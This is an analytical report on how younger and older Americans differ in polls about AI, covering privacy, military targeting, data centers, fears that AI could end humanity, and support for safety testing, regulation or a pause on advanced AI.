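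Gottfried and colleagues found that roughly seven in ten adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expect it to become more secure. They did not break this result down by age. In a poll of voters, Fox News found that more under-30s thought AI hurts than helps in every area it asked about, including privacy. This doesn't show whether young voters are more negative about AI and privacy than older voters.

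### Military use and the environment

The widest age gaps on any specific use of AI concern the military. Quinnipiac University asked separately whether people supported the military using AI to select targets and using it for surveillance for security purposes. It also asked about building an AI data center, which houses the computers that AI runs on, in their community. These are the percentages opposed.

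| Generation | Selecting military targets | Military surveillance | Local data center |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation Z | 69 | 58 | 74 |
| Millennials | 60 | 49 | 64 |
| Generation X | 47 | 37 | 64 |
| Baby Boomers | 40 | 36 | 59 |
| Silent Generation | 32 | 29 | 54 |
| Age gap | +37 | +29 | +20 |

The generations still differ on targeting when people without an opinion are excluded, with 74% of Generation Z and 41% of the Silent Generation opposed. Generation Z also differs from the much larger Boomer generation by 29 points.

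Political party explains at most part of the age gap in opposition to AI targeting. Young people lean Democratic, and 72% of Democrats opposed AI targeting, compared with 27% of Republicans. But Generation Z as a whole opposed it almost as much as Democrats did, even though only 43% of 18- to 29-year-olds in the Harvard Institute of Politics' spring 2026 poll were Democrats or leaned toward the party.

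Some of the opposition to using AI to choose military targets may be opposition to military action in general. In the Harvard poll, which began three days after Quinnipiac's ended, 55% of respondents thought recent American military operations against Iran were not in the best interest of the American people. Someone who distrusts the military's choice of targets might object whether a person or an AI system chooses them. Quinnipiac did not ask about targeting without AI, so its results don't show how much of the opposition is to AI itself.

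Older people are also less likely to oppose data centers, though the gap between younger people and Boomers shrinks from 15 points to 11 when people without an opinion are excluded. Opponents of all ages most often cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), and 41% mentioned noise.

Environmental concern could be one reason young people object more. The Yale Youth Poll found that voters under 35 were far more concerned about AI's environmental impact than voters in general, who ranked it second to last among the risks listed. Young voters put less emphasis than the full sample on cyberattacks, AI replacing blue-collar workers, and a possible superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans).

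These are the clearest examples of worries that are more common among older people, but they depend on how people ranked the risks. If young voters rank the environment higher, they have to rank another risk lower, even if they worry about that risk as much as older voters do. The result on blue-collar work is also hard to reconcile with Pew's and Quinnipiac's finding that young people expect more job losses overall. Perhaps young people are thinking mainly of office work, where many of them hope to start their careers.

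### Benefits

The best evidence that younger people still expect more good from AI is YouGov's May 2026 poll for *The Economist*. In it, 45% of under-30s thought AI was somewhat or very likely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, compared with less than a third of people 45 and over. Young adults were also the most likely to be optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society (33%) and people aged 45 to 64 the least likely (19%), but pessimists outnumbered optimists in every age group.

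In the same poll, 60% of under-30s were worried about jobs they rely on, so at least 5% must hold both this hope and that worry, and the true overlap is probably much larger. The two views are compatible, since AI could make the country richer while costing some families a paycheck.

Other polls cast doubt on whether young people are more hopeful overall. Pew's February 2026 survey found under-30s no more likely than people 65 and over to expect AI to have a positive effect on society. In the Fox News poll, young voters were more likely to say AI hurts than helps the national economy and American competitiveness with other countries. Voters as a whole leaned toward "helps" only on competitiveness. YouGov's result is a reason to doubt that young people are gloomier about everything, but it is not strong evidence that they expect more prosperity, because its question was narrower than Pew's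 and its respondents were volunteers.

Younger and older people have similar expectations of AI in medicine. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 44% of Generation Z and 48% of Boomers thought AI would do more good than harm in health care. The age gap was wider when CBS News asked about AI companies' motives, with 65% of under-30s and 79% of people 65 and over saying the companies were encouraging the use of AI to make scientific and medical advances.

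That result doesn't necessarily mean young people are more cynical about AI companies, because they were also less likely to say that the companies wanted to replace human workers (72% against 80%) or gain more power (71% against 79%). Careless respondents claiming to be young could also have produced some of this pattern, since random answers would pull all three results toward 50%.

Age makes little difference to which benefits of AI people consider most important. In the Yale Youth Poll, young voters and the full sample ranked the same four benefits highest: supporting people with disabilities, breakthroughs in medicine and science, doing dangerous jobs, and translating languages in real time. Both groups ranked self-driving transportation and easier access to artistic expression lowest.

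## Who worries more that AI could end humanity?

Younger Americans were more worried in 2023. That April, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of people 65 and over. Young adults were also more enthusiastic about AI than older ones that year. It is unclear whether the gap in concern is still that wide. A poll from August 2025 suggests that younger adults were still more worried, but by a smaller margin. Polls in 2026 have found widespread concern, but reports on them seldom give figures by age.

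### YouGov's 2023 poll

Between April 7 and 11, 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how likely the human race was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how much this concerned them. It then asked about nine possible causes, none of which it had mentioned before, including AI. The 10% who said AI could not possibly end humanity skipped the question about how much that concerned them.

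Skipping these people means nobody reports concern about something they think can't happen. But concern still doesn't measure likelihood, because someone who is very concerned may think the event is probable, or improbable but too terrible to ignore. For example, 62% thought an "act of God" was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one, perhaps because some believers don't regard it as a disaster.

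YouGov gave exact age figures for AI and described the differences for most other causes in words.

| Possible cause | Adults at least somewhat concerned | Were the young more concerned? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | No difference |
| World war | 66% | No difference |
| Pandemic | 53% | Not described |
| Climate change | 52% | Yes, by about as much as for AI |
| AI | 46% | Yes, 60% against 30% |
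| Act of God | 42% | Yes, by about as much as for AI |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | Yes, by about as much as for AI |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | Yes, by about as much as for AI |
| Alien invasion | 25% | Yes, by about as much as for AI |

A 30-point gap is too large to be due to chance. If each of the two age groups made up a fifth of the sample, the margin of error after weighting would be about 12 points. YouGov's first poll, with 20,810 respondents, also found that older people were less concerned.

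Careless respondents who claim to be young are a more serious worry in an opt-in poll like this one, but random answers from them would have lowered the young group's 60%. Two of the five possible answers count as concerned, so people choosing at random would be "concerned" about 40% of the time.

Respondents who say yes to everything could have inflated the 30-point gap between YouGov's youngest and oldest groups. If they made up 12% of the young respondents, the same share that claimed to be submariners in Pew's test, removing them would leave 55% of the rest concerned about AI. If they made up a quarter, removing them would leave 47% concerned, still 17 points above the oldest group. The true gap may therefore be smaller, but these respondents are unlikely to explain all of it.

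### Expecting the end soon

In the same poll, 30% of under-30s thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of people 65 and over. YouGov found that the difference narrowed over longer periods. Among all adults, 18% thought humanity was likely to end within ten years, and 51% within 1,000 years.

So young people stood out mainly for expecting humanity to end soon, and much less for their view of the distant future. If they had been unusually worried about what would happen in 500 years, their worry would look like long-horizon caution on behalf of later generations. But a disaster within ten years would kill the respondents themselves and most people they know, and someone can dread that without thinking about people not yet born.

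Young people were also more concerned about humanity ending, whatever the cause (62% against 29%). YouGov noted that this 33-point gap is larger than the 17-point gap in expecting the end within a decade, and concluded that age affects concern as well as belief. But the ratios are similar. Young people were 2.1 times as likely as older people to be concerned and 2.3 times as likely to expect the end within a decade, so neither gap is clearly larger.

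The answers about longer periods support YouGov's conclusion better, because the two groups' beliefs were closer together there but their concern presumably still differed. Among under-30s, 62% were concerned about extinction and only 30% thought it likely within ten years, so at least 32% of under-30s, and at least half of those concerned, did not think it likely that soon.

One reason for younger people to be more concerned than older people with the same beliefs is that they have longer to live. Suppose the chance of extinction were 0.1% every year. Someone with 60 years left would face a 1 − 0.999^60, or 5.8%, risk of dying in the catastrophe, compared with 1 − 0.999^15, or 1.5%, for someone with 15 years left. The younger person's risk would be almost four times as high, even if both agreed about the annual chance of extinction.

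But this explanation should apply to every cause of extinction, and it fails for nuclear weapons and world war, which concerned young and old equally. Older people may have had an offsetting reason to fear war, since anyone aged 65 in 2023 grew up during the Cold War, when governments were preparing for nuclear war. YouGov didn't ask for reasons, so this is only a guess.

### AI in particular, or disaster in general?

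In April 2023, the age gap in concern about AI ending humanity was no larger than the gap in concern about humanity ending at all. Among under-30s, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 62% about humanity ending at all. Among people 65 and over, the figures were 30% and 29%. This suggests that young people did not judge AI to be especially dangerous.

The similar age gaps for asteroids and aliens also suggest that young people's greater worry did not come from a judgment specific to AI. Young people have no special knowledge of asteroids, and nothing happened in 2023 to make an alien invasion look more likely. A simpler explanation is that many young people expected things to end badly and said so about most of the causes YouGov listed.

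A general expectation of disaster doesn't fit the results perfectly either. Concern about nuclear weapons ending humanity didn't vary with age, so roughly two-thirds of people 65 and over must have been concerned about it. Yet only 29% of them had said they were concerned about humanity ending. Under-30s were much more consistent, with about 66% concerned about nuclear weapons and 62% about humanity ending. The same mismatch in the full sample therefore seems to have come mostly from older respondents.

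Older people may not have been thinking of nuclear war when they answered the general question, and then found it frightening once YouGov named it. If so, the 33-point gap in general concern overstates how differently young and old people felt. It would also mean that older people could worry about extinction, but that in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, not many of them yet took AI seriously as a cause. The age gap on AI could then shrink as older people hear more about its dangers, even if young people stay just as worried.

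YouGov (2025) provides a better test. In August 2025, it asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. People who expect every kind of disaster couldn't choose them all, so general pessimism has much less effect on the results. These are the percentages choosing each cause.

| Cause | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ | Age gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
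| Nuclear war | 61 | 54 | 50 | 56 | +5 |
| Climate change | 49 | 40 | 25 | 26 | +23 |
| Robots or AI | 21 | 18 | 15 | 11 | +10 |
| Pandemic | 20 | 29 | 24 | 31 | −11 |
| Asteroid | 13 | 23 | 25 | 24 | −11 |
| Volcano or tsunami | 13 | 15 | 14 | 19 | −6 |
| Zombie apocalypse | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | +6 |
| Alien invasion | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

People under 30 chose AI almost twice as often as people 65 and over, and the share fell steadily with age. The 10-point gap is a little larger than the margin of error, which is about 8 points after weighting. Both groups named about two causes per person, so the gap isn't explained by young people picking more causes. AI ranked third among under-30s, roughly level with pandemics, and seventh among people 65 and over, behind the death of the bees.

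Young people were much more concerned than older people about an asteroid in 2023, when respondents could express concern about every threat, but were less likely to choose it when respondents had to be selective. Their concern about asteroids in 2023 therefore looks like general pessimism. Young people were more concerned than older people about AI and climate change under both formats, so at least part of their worry about AI seems to reflect a view of AI itself.

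Carelessness is unlikely to explain the age gap for AI. The 6% of young people who chose a zombie apocalypse were probably joking or not paying attention. But if many respondents had answered at random, about as many should have chosen aliens as zombies, and only 2% of under-30s chose aliens.

These results are still weak evidence of how worried people were. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible can choose AI as the most likely cause, while someone terrified of AI can leave it out because three other causes seem more likely. About a fifth of young people chose AI, compared with the 60% who had been concerned about it in 2023, but this doesn't show that concern fell because the two figures measure different things.

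### When young people were the exception

A month after YouGov's poll, a Quinnipiac University poll appeared to find the opposite pattern. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,819 adults from May 18 to 22, 2023, and asked whether AI would help or threaten humanity. According to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023), 54% said it would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help. Quinnipiac's analyst Tim Malloy said Americans took the darker view "with the exception of the youngest". Young people were evidently more favorable to AI than everyone else, but The Hill gives no percentages by age, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

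In YouGov's April poll, young people were the most worried that AI would end humanity, but in Quinnipiac's May poll they were the least likely to call it a threat. Opinion is unlikely to have reversed in a month. The difference more likely comes from the question format, as with Pew's and Quinnipiac's questions about concern and excitement. This time Quinnipiac made people weigh AI's dangers against its benefits, while YouGov asked about only one danger.

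This can be made precise. Let H be how heavily a person weighs the harm AI might do, B how heavily they weigh its benefits, and t the level of harm at which they would call themselves concerned. Then they answer

- "threaten" if H is greater than B
- "concerned" if H is greater than t.

With a threshold of t = 5, a 25-year-old with H = 6 and B = 8 is concerned about AI but expects it to help humanity. A 70-year-old with H = 3 and B = 1 is not concerned, but sees so little benefit in AI that they would answer "threaten". If enough people resemble these two, younger people will be more likely to say they are concerned when a pollster asks about concern, and older people will be more likely to say "threaten" when a pollster asks whether AI will help or threaten humanity.

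Pew's results from that summer fit this account, since under-30s were much more likely than people 65 and over to be more excited than concerned about AI.

"Threaten humanity" is also much broader than "cause the end of the human race". A person who expects AI to destroy jobs, flood elections with fake videos and leave people lonelier could reasonably say it threatens humanity without expecting anyone to die. Older people may have had harms like these in mind. Differences between the samples could also have contributed, since YouGov's respondents were volunteers, but they aren't needed to explain the contradiction.

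Young people are no longer the exception when pollsters ask them to weigh good against bad. Gallup's *AI*, a 2025 report on whether Americans see AI as a new kind of threat, offered two descriptions. Half of adults chose the one in which AI "threatens to harm humans and society", and half chose the one in which it is the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use well. Gallup found little difference by age. (It found a large difference between people who use AI and people who don't, which may matter for why young people changed their minds.)

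In 2026, young adults were the most negative about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys on this question, each of about 1,300 adults from a probability panel.

| Age | Negative, Feb.–March | Positive, Feb.–March | Negative, June–July | Positive, June–July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
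| 18–29 | 53 | 9 | 47 | 11 |
| 30–49 | 47 | 20 | 42 | 21 |
| 50–64 | 36 | 16 | 40 | 14 |
| 65+ | 32 | 21 | 30 | 21 |

The age gap in negative views was +21 points in the first survey and +17 in the second, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Most of the same people took part in both surveys, so the two results are not fully independent. Leaving out unsure respondents barely changes the summer gap, which becomes +18.

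Quinnipiac, Gallup and Annenberg worded their questions differently, and Annenberg asked about the country instead of humanity, so their results can't be joined into a single trend line. But young people went from more favorable than other adults in 2023 to clearly less favorable in 2026, as they did in Pew's longer series. The contradiction between the April and May 2023 polls depended on young people seeing large benefits in AI, and far fewer of them now do.

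### Polls since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are that AI could end humanity. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that it had fallen to 36% by late 2024. YouGov (2025) found that it rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% in a survey that ended on April 2, 2026.

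The 10-point drop by late 2024 and the later recovery both exceed the margin of error of about 5 points. Young people alone can't have caused the drop. They are about a fifth of adults, so their concern would have had to fall by 50 points, from 60% to 10%, to lower the national figure by 10. Other age groups must have become less worried too, but the totals don't show whether they changed more or less than young people did. YouGov's June 2025 article, which describes the recovery, does not compare age groups.

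Differences in self-reported knowledge of AI might help explain the age gap. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, concern was higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI (49%) than among adults in general (36%). In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 34% of under-30s said they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5% of people 65 and over. If people who claim a lot of knowledge are about 15 points more likely to be concerned than everyone else, this difference in knowledge would create an age gap of roughly 4 or 5 points.

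Politics could explain a little more of the age gap. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives (45% and 44%). Young adults are more liberal than older ones. But if the share of liberals were 15 points higher among the young and the share of conservatives 15 points lower, the 17-point difference in concern between the two groups would produce an age gap of only about 3 points. Neither knowledge nor politics comes close to explaining a gap as large as the one in 2023.

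Several pollsters asked about AI and human survival in 2026, and their headline figures range from about a quarter of the public to about three-quarters, with the highest from Quinnipiac University. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll by the magazine *The Argument* of 3,008 registered voters, few of whom ranked AI among their top issues. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults.

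| Poll | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *The Argument*, May–June | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, March–April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
| *Politico*, September | At least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

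Most of this spread probably comes from how the questions were worded. It takes less conviction to be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival than to think extinction is likely. YouGov also let people say they were not sure, and 18% did, while only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Excluding both groups, YouGov's figure would be 54% and Quinnipiac's 74%, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 20.

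Some of the difference may be a real increase, because the September polls, unlike YouGov's spring poll, followed prominent warnings about AI. Quinnipiac mentions warnings about rogue AI agents, and Landymore mentions a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month and accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

None of this shows which age group worries more now. Landymore breaks the *Politico* results down by vote but not by age. He reports that 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance of destruction. Quinnipiac's summary of its 73% result doesn't give age figures either. That national figure could reflect concern among 88% of the young and 58% of the old, or the same level of concern in every group.

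The September polls show that many people who fear for humanity are thinking of humans using AI to do harm, rather than AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so many people must fear both. A young person and an old person who are equally worried about human survival could have different events in mind, such as a war fought with AI weapons or a system that escapes human control.

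General feelings about AI are a poor guide to the missing age figures. In 2023, young people were less likely than older people to be more concerned than excited about AI, but twice as likely to worry that it would end the human race. Their lower general concern in YouGov's spring 2026 survey therefore doesn't show that they feared extinction less. Asked to choose any number of words to describe how they felt about advances in AI, 39% of under-30s chose "concerned", compared with 53% of people 65 and over. Young people were also much more likely to trust AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions (38% against 11%), though careless answers could have inflated their figure.

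## Do age groups differ over regulating or slowing AI?

Most Americans of every age want more regulation of AI, and younger and older adults are about equally likely to think the government has done too little. Younger voters are less supportive of regulation than older ones when pollsters set safety rules against innovation or warn of government control, although the widest gaps come from a web-panel poll whose young respondents look unusual. Poll results conflict on which age group is more worried by the pace of AI development. Most people of every age doubt that government policy will make sure AI is used appropriately.

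### More regulation or less

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the best age figures on regulation in general, because it used a probability panel and asked the same question twice in 2026. The question was whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. All figures are percentages.

| Age | Too little, Feb.–March | Too little, June–July | Too much, Feb.–March | Too much, June–July |
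| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 70 | 74 | 10 | 9 |
| 30–49 | 57 | 64 | 12 | 12 |
| 50–64 | 65 | 67 | 6 | 5 |
| 65+ | 73 | 70 | 3 | 6 |

The age gap in the share answering "too little" was −3 points in the first survey and +4 in the second. With 213 people in the youngest group and 289 in the oldest, the margin of error after weighting is about 10 points, so neither gap is statistically significant. Unsure respondents made up no more than 3% of any age group, so they can't explain the lack of a clear difference.

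The only clear age difference in the table is from the spring, when people aged 30 to 49 were 16 points less likely than the oldest group to say the government had done too little. The margin of error was about 9 points. By summer the difference had shrunk to 6 points. Party matters far more than age, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying "too little" in the summer survey.

Other polls find that most people want more regulation. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also advises on political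 messages.

Navigator Research found that majorities in every generation want more regulation of AI, though the size of those majorities could still differ widely. Among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation, 9 points below the public as a whole. Enthusiasm for AI seems to lower demand for regulation only a little.

A poll of voters did find that older people see AI regulation as more urgent. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May survey for Fox News of 1,002 registered voters chosen at random from a national voter file. Among voters under 30, 69% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. If about 130 respondents were under 30 and 280 were 65 or over, the margin of error on this 15-point gap would be around 10 points, so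 the gap is probably real.

This is compatible with Annenberg's result, because someone can believe the government has done too little about AI and still think other problems are more pressing. The surveys also covered different people, since many young adults aren't registered to vote. Still, older voters currently feel more urgency about AI, which may make them more likely to press for new laws.

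### Standards and testing before release

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about specific rules, and its poll has the largest age gaps on AI policy. The last column compares the youngest and oldest groups, excluding people who were not sure.

| Percentage in favor | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Age gap | Gap among those with a view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
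| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 46 | 72 | 76 | 83 | −37 | −36 |
| Establishing the government's AI testing office in law | 41 | 61 | 65 | 78 | −37 | −36 |
| A formal safety review before release | 44 | 69 | 66 | 74 | −30 | −30 |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 51 | 68 | 74 | 78 | −27 | −29 |
| Standards set by government, not by companies | 49 | 62 | 54 | 75 | −26 | −25 |
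| Required instead of voluntary review | 50 | 62 | 67 | 74 | −24 | −19 |
| A guaranteed "off switch" | 74 | 83 | 87 | 94 | −20 | −13 |
| Government safety testing of AI models | 51 | 60 | 59 | 64 | −13 | −10 |
| Regulatory guardrails instead of no regulation | 75 | 71 | 79 | 84 | −9 | −5 |

The margin of error for comparing these two groups is about 9 to 12 points, depending on the question. Every gap exceeds it except the one on guardrails. The gap on government testing only barely exceeds it, and falls within it when people who were unsure are excluded.

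"Not sure" answers explain very little of the larger age gaps. In the poll on the safety-testing bill, 22% of voters under 35 were unsure, compared with 14% of those 65 and over. The gap in opposition was much wider, with 32% of the younger group and 4% of the older group against the bill.

Careless answers could explain part of the gap. The institute tried to reduce their effect by weighting people according to whether they passed attention checks. Its results also limit how common such answers could have been. Someone choosing at random among three answers would pick guardrails over no regulation a third of the time. If everyone else under 35 picked guardrails, 37.5% of the group would have to answer at random to produce the actual 75%. Removing that many random answers from the safety-testing bill question would raise support among the young from 46% to 54%, still 29 points below the oldest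 group.

Racial makeup might account for another small part of the age gap. About half of the voters under 35 were white, compared with 90% of those 65 and over, and white voters were more likely to support the bill (76%) than Black voters (57%) or Hispanic voters (54%). If support within each racial group were the same at every age, these differences would produce an age gap of 7 or 8 points. A similar calculation for education gives a gap of about 2 points.

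A better reason to distrust the size of the gaps is that the institute's young respondents don't match those in random samples on the two subjects where they can be compared.

- When the institute asked its own version of the concern-or-excitement question, 41% of voters under 35 were somewhat or mostly concerned, compared with 73% of those 65 and over, a gap of −32 points. Pew's gap in the same month was −4.
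- Asked to choose between banning new data centers in their community and allowing them without any AI-specific regulation, 49% of the institute's young voters and 65% of its oldest voters chose a ban. In the same month, the Annenberg Public Policy Center began a survey in which the young were more opposed, with 70% of under-30s and 57% of people 65 and over against new data centers in their area. Quinnipiac had also found more opposition among the young in March.

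The wording differs in both cases, and the institute's youngest bracket runs to 34 and includes only likely voters. Those differences could easily change the size of a gap. They are less likely to reverse one, as happened with data centers. The institute's young respondents seem to have been more relaxed about AI than young Americans in general, so its age gaps on policy are probably too wide as well. (The institute campaigns for regulation, but that gives it no obvious reason to make young voters look skeptical of its proposals.)

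In September, Quinnipiac University found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. Support among adults under 35 must have been higher than the 46% of that group who supported the safety-testing bill. People under 35 make up about 28% of adults, so if only 46% of them had supported the standards, support among older adults would have had to be (86 − 0.28 × 46) / 0.72, or 102%. Even if 95% of older adults supported the standards, 63% of those under 35 would have had to as well.

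A clear majority of young adults must therefore have told pollsters they would accept slower development. That suggests some caution about the long term, though people who see little benefit in AI may not think of slower progress as a loss.

### Innovation or public protection

The age gap on safety rules appears even in a poll that used random sampling. Balara reports that in May, Fox News asked voters whether regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first. Among voters under 30, 66% chose the public interest, compared with 88% of those 65 and over. That 22-point gap is about twice the likely margin of error. Undecided voters can't explain it, because only about 1% of all voters chose neither.

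The Fox News poll is the strongest evidence that younger Americans are less cautious on AI policy. Fox News drew its sample from voter records, so people couldn't volunteer for it, and asked voters to choose between protection and innovation. Young voters chose protection less often than older voters did, but still twice as often as they chose innovation.

However, the age pattern depends on the trade-off voters are asked about. Five months earlier, in December 2025, the same pollsters found the opposite pattern when they asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters under 30 were more likely to support the slower pace than voters 65 and over.

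The two polls may differ because competition with China is a stronger argument for speed among older voters, while innovation is a stronger one among younger voters. Consistent with this, the AI Policy Institute found that 87% of voters 65 and over chose keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's advantage as the main goal of AI policy, compared with 54% of those under 35. The alternative, giving developers freedom to innovate, was chosen by 6% of the oldest group and 23% of the youngest. A change in opinion between the two polls is a less likely explanation, because young Americans were becoming more wary of AI over this period, which should have made them more protective in May.

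One of the institute's results doesn't fit this explanation. The institute told voters that some leaders wanted to stay ahead of foreign competitors, then asked them to choose between more safety review and helping American companies develop AI quickly. Older voters were still much more likely than younger ones to choose safety review (78% against 55%). This result would be misleading if the institute's young respondents were unusually relaxed about AI, but it leaves the effect of the China argument uncertain.

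### Is AI developing too fast?

Questions about the pace of AI are simpler than questions about rules, but the results still conflict. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 61% and 65% of every age group in Pew's February 2026 survey said AI was advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives the figures for all adults as 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure.

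Three months later, YouGov found a clear age gap in the other main polling series on the pace of AI development. In *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), 64% of under-30s and 79% of people 65 and over said development was moving too fast. A third of under-30s said the pace was about right, the largest share of any age group.

The "not sure" option may explain much of the difference between Pew's result and YouGov's. YouGov's published answers for all adults (71% too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slow) add up to 100%, so they leave no room for people who were unsure. On Pew's question about AI's effect on society, 8% of under-30s and 21% of people 65 and over were unsure. If the same shares were unsure about pace, and 63% of each group said "too quickly", then among people with a view the figures would be

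- 63 / 92, or 68%, of the youngest group
- 63 / 79, or 80%, of the oldest.

Those are close to YouGov's 64% and 79%. There would then be an age gap among people with an opinion, which Pew's result doesn't show because so many older people had no opinion.

A third poll makes this explanation harder to accept. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adates by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted from September 24 to 28 using AmeriSpeak, the probability panel run by NORC at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives 27% for "about right" and 8% for "too slow", which leaves almost nobody unsure. Yet people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of development than people 60 and over.

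If under-30s were a fifth of the AP-NORC sample and people 60 and over were three-tenths, a gap between them would have to be about 8 points to be clearly larger than chance. Without the exact size of the gap, the safest conclusion is that young adults were at least as concerned as older ones. Even this cautious reading is far from YouGov's result, a 15-point gap in the opposite direction.

Differences between the samples are a more likely reason for the two polls' disagreement than news about AI over the summer. Fortune notes that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models had called for a slowdown, which might have made young people more worried. But to reverse the gap, older people would probably also have had to become less worried. YouGov's respondents are volunteers, and some may have answered carelessly, though that can't explain the whole disagreement. If 12% of YouGov's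 under-30s had answered at random, removing them would raise the young group's figure only from 64% to 68%.

Two probability panels found either no age gap or more concern among the young, while one opt-in poll found more concern among the old. This evidence suggests that young Americans are no more comfortable than older Americans with the speed of AI development, but it doesn't establish that they are less comfortable.

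### Slowing, pausing or banning

People who say AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want to stop it. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 47% of adults wanted American AI companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News similarly concluded that month that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

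Polling by the AI Policy Institute shows how much support for a ban on more powerful AI depends on the alternative. The proposed ban would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than existing systems until research proved that such systems would be safe. The institute asked people to choose first between the ban and no regulation, then between the ban and regulatory guardrails. These are the percentages who chose the ban.

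| Alternative | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Age gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regulation | 64 | 53 | 61 | 74 | −10 |
| Regulatory guardrails | 24 | 20 | 19 | 21 | +3 |

Neither age gap exceeds the margin of error, which is about 11 points for the first row and about 10 for the second. Changing the alternative from nothing to guardrails lowers support for a ban by 40 points among the young and 53 among the old. Many people who prefer a ban to nothing evidently want some restraint and choose guardrails when offered them. A headline saying that most voters of a given age "support a ban" on more powerful AI would be accurate for the first version of the question but badly wrong for the second.

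The result is also odd because, in the same poll, 64% of voters under 35 chose a ban over no regulation, while 46% supported a bill that would merely require safety tests. Young voters don't seem to want AI companies left alone. The institute told respondents that opponents thought the bill would slow innovation and give the government too much control, but gave no arguments against the ban. Such arguments may sway young people more than older people, or young people may hold weaker opinions that change with the wording.

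Age groups differ more clearly over very capable AI. In the institute's poll, 76% of voters under 35 and 91% of those 65 and over agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That 15-point gap exceeds the margin of error of about 9 points.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette survey for the Future of Life Institute, allows a comparison between broader age groups. The institute campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI. The pollsters interviewed 2,000 adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and asked how companies should develop "superhuman AI", which they described as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all mental tasks. They classed 64% of adults as "not bought in" because they said it should never be developed, or only after people had confirmed that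 it could be controlled and made safe.

Bryson Gillette published the age makeup of this group, in which 45% were 55 or over. The shares within each age group follow from that:

share of an age group not bought in = (share of all adults not bought in × age group's share of those not bought in) / age group's share of adults

If people 55 and over are 38% of adults, then 76% of them were not bought in (0.64 × 0.45 / 0.38), compared with 57% of people aged 18 to 54 (0.64 × 0.55 / 0.62). This 19-point difference is several times the margin of error before weighting, about 4 points. If the older group made up 40% of adults, the difference would still be 13 points.

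At the other end, 16% of adults were "bought in", meaning they wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. People aged 18 to 34 made up 39% of this group. By the same calculation, about 22% of adults under 35 and 14% of older adults were bought in. Younger adults were therefore more willing to let development continue, although only a minority of them actively favored it.

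In this survey, adults aged 18 to 54 and those 55 and over gave the most support to the same three approaches to regulating AI, in the same order: slow, heavily regulated development, then regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, then regulation like that for software. Just under two-thirds of all adults supported an immediate pause until companies prove that advanced AI is safe, but a pause wasn't among the top three for either age group.

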